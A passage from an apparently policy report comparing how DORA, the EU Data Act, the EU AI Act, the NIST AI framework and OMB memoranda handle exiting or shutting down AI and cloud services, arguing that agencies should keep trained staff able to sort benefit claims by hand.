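The strictest rules on exit apply to finance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28(8), banks, insurers and other financial firms must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must plan for the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service, and be able to leave without disrupting their business. They must also test their exit plans, review them periodically, and identify another supplier or a way to bring the service in-house.

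DORA would require a bank that used AI to check loan applications to prepare properly for the loss of its supplier. But the bank could comply by running a similar model on its own computers, which would replace one model with another rather than withdrawing AI. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business going. The bank might choose to use trained staff for this, but the regulation doesn't require it.

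The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers cloud services in every sector, including software that customers use online. As adopted in 2023, it lets a supplier require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer. The supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027 it may no longer charge for switching, although this ban doesn't cover services built mostly to one customer's specifications. Customers can take their data to another supplier or to their own computers, but they have no right to the supplier's model. The Act therefore helps customers substitute another system, and it helps with withdrawal only because people sorting claims by hand need the data too.

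The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard an output or halt the system safely. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and must tell the supplier and the authorities. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits, though a tool that only sorts claims into queues might fall outside the list.

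When the duties apply, they will give someone the power, and sometimes the obligation, to stop a system, but they won't ensure that the agency can pay claimants the next day. Organisations must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but a person who is competent to oversee a sorting tool may still be unable to sort 50 claims a day without it.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, comes closer to requiring fallback capacity. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and that they make someone responsible for deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended. It also recommends that they consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they manage risks. This is the clearest support for withdrawal in any of these texts, but the framework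 is voluntary and doesn't specify how much capacity to keep.

US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum practices, and they must have a plan for doing so. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave them a year, until April 2026, to document those practices. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on federal benefits, and requires a fail-safe where practicable. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes minimum practices under both the Biden and Trump administrations, so the general approach has survived a change of president.

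The duty covers fewer systems than it seems to. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, which is another reason to prevent a pilot from drifting into permanent use. Agencies can also decide that a use isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a state unemployment office like Nevada's.

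| Rule | Status | Substitution | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms since January 2025 | Secures it, with tested exit plans | Requires business continuity, but AI can provide it |
| EU Data Act | Binding on cloud suppliers since September 2025 | Secures it, with time limits on switching | Helps only by releasing data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Doesn't address it | Secures the power to stop, but not the staff to carry on |
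| NIST framework | Voluntary since January 2023 | Covers replacing a system | Asks for safe decommissioning and for non-AI alternatives |
| OMB memorandum | Binding on US federal agencies since April 2025 | Recommends contract terms against lock-in | Requires a plan to stop, but not the staff to carry on |

An agency could comply with every binding rule in this table and still have nobody left who can sort a claim. In her approval, the director can set how many claims a day people must be able to sort within two working days of a shutdown, and how many within 30. The rehearsals would test the first number directly. For the second, the head of claims would check each year how many people in the reserve still work at the agency and have practised recently.
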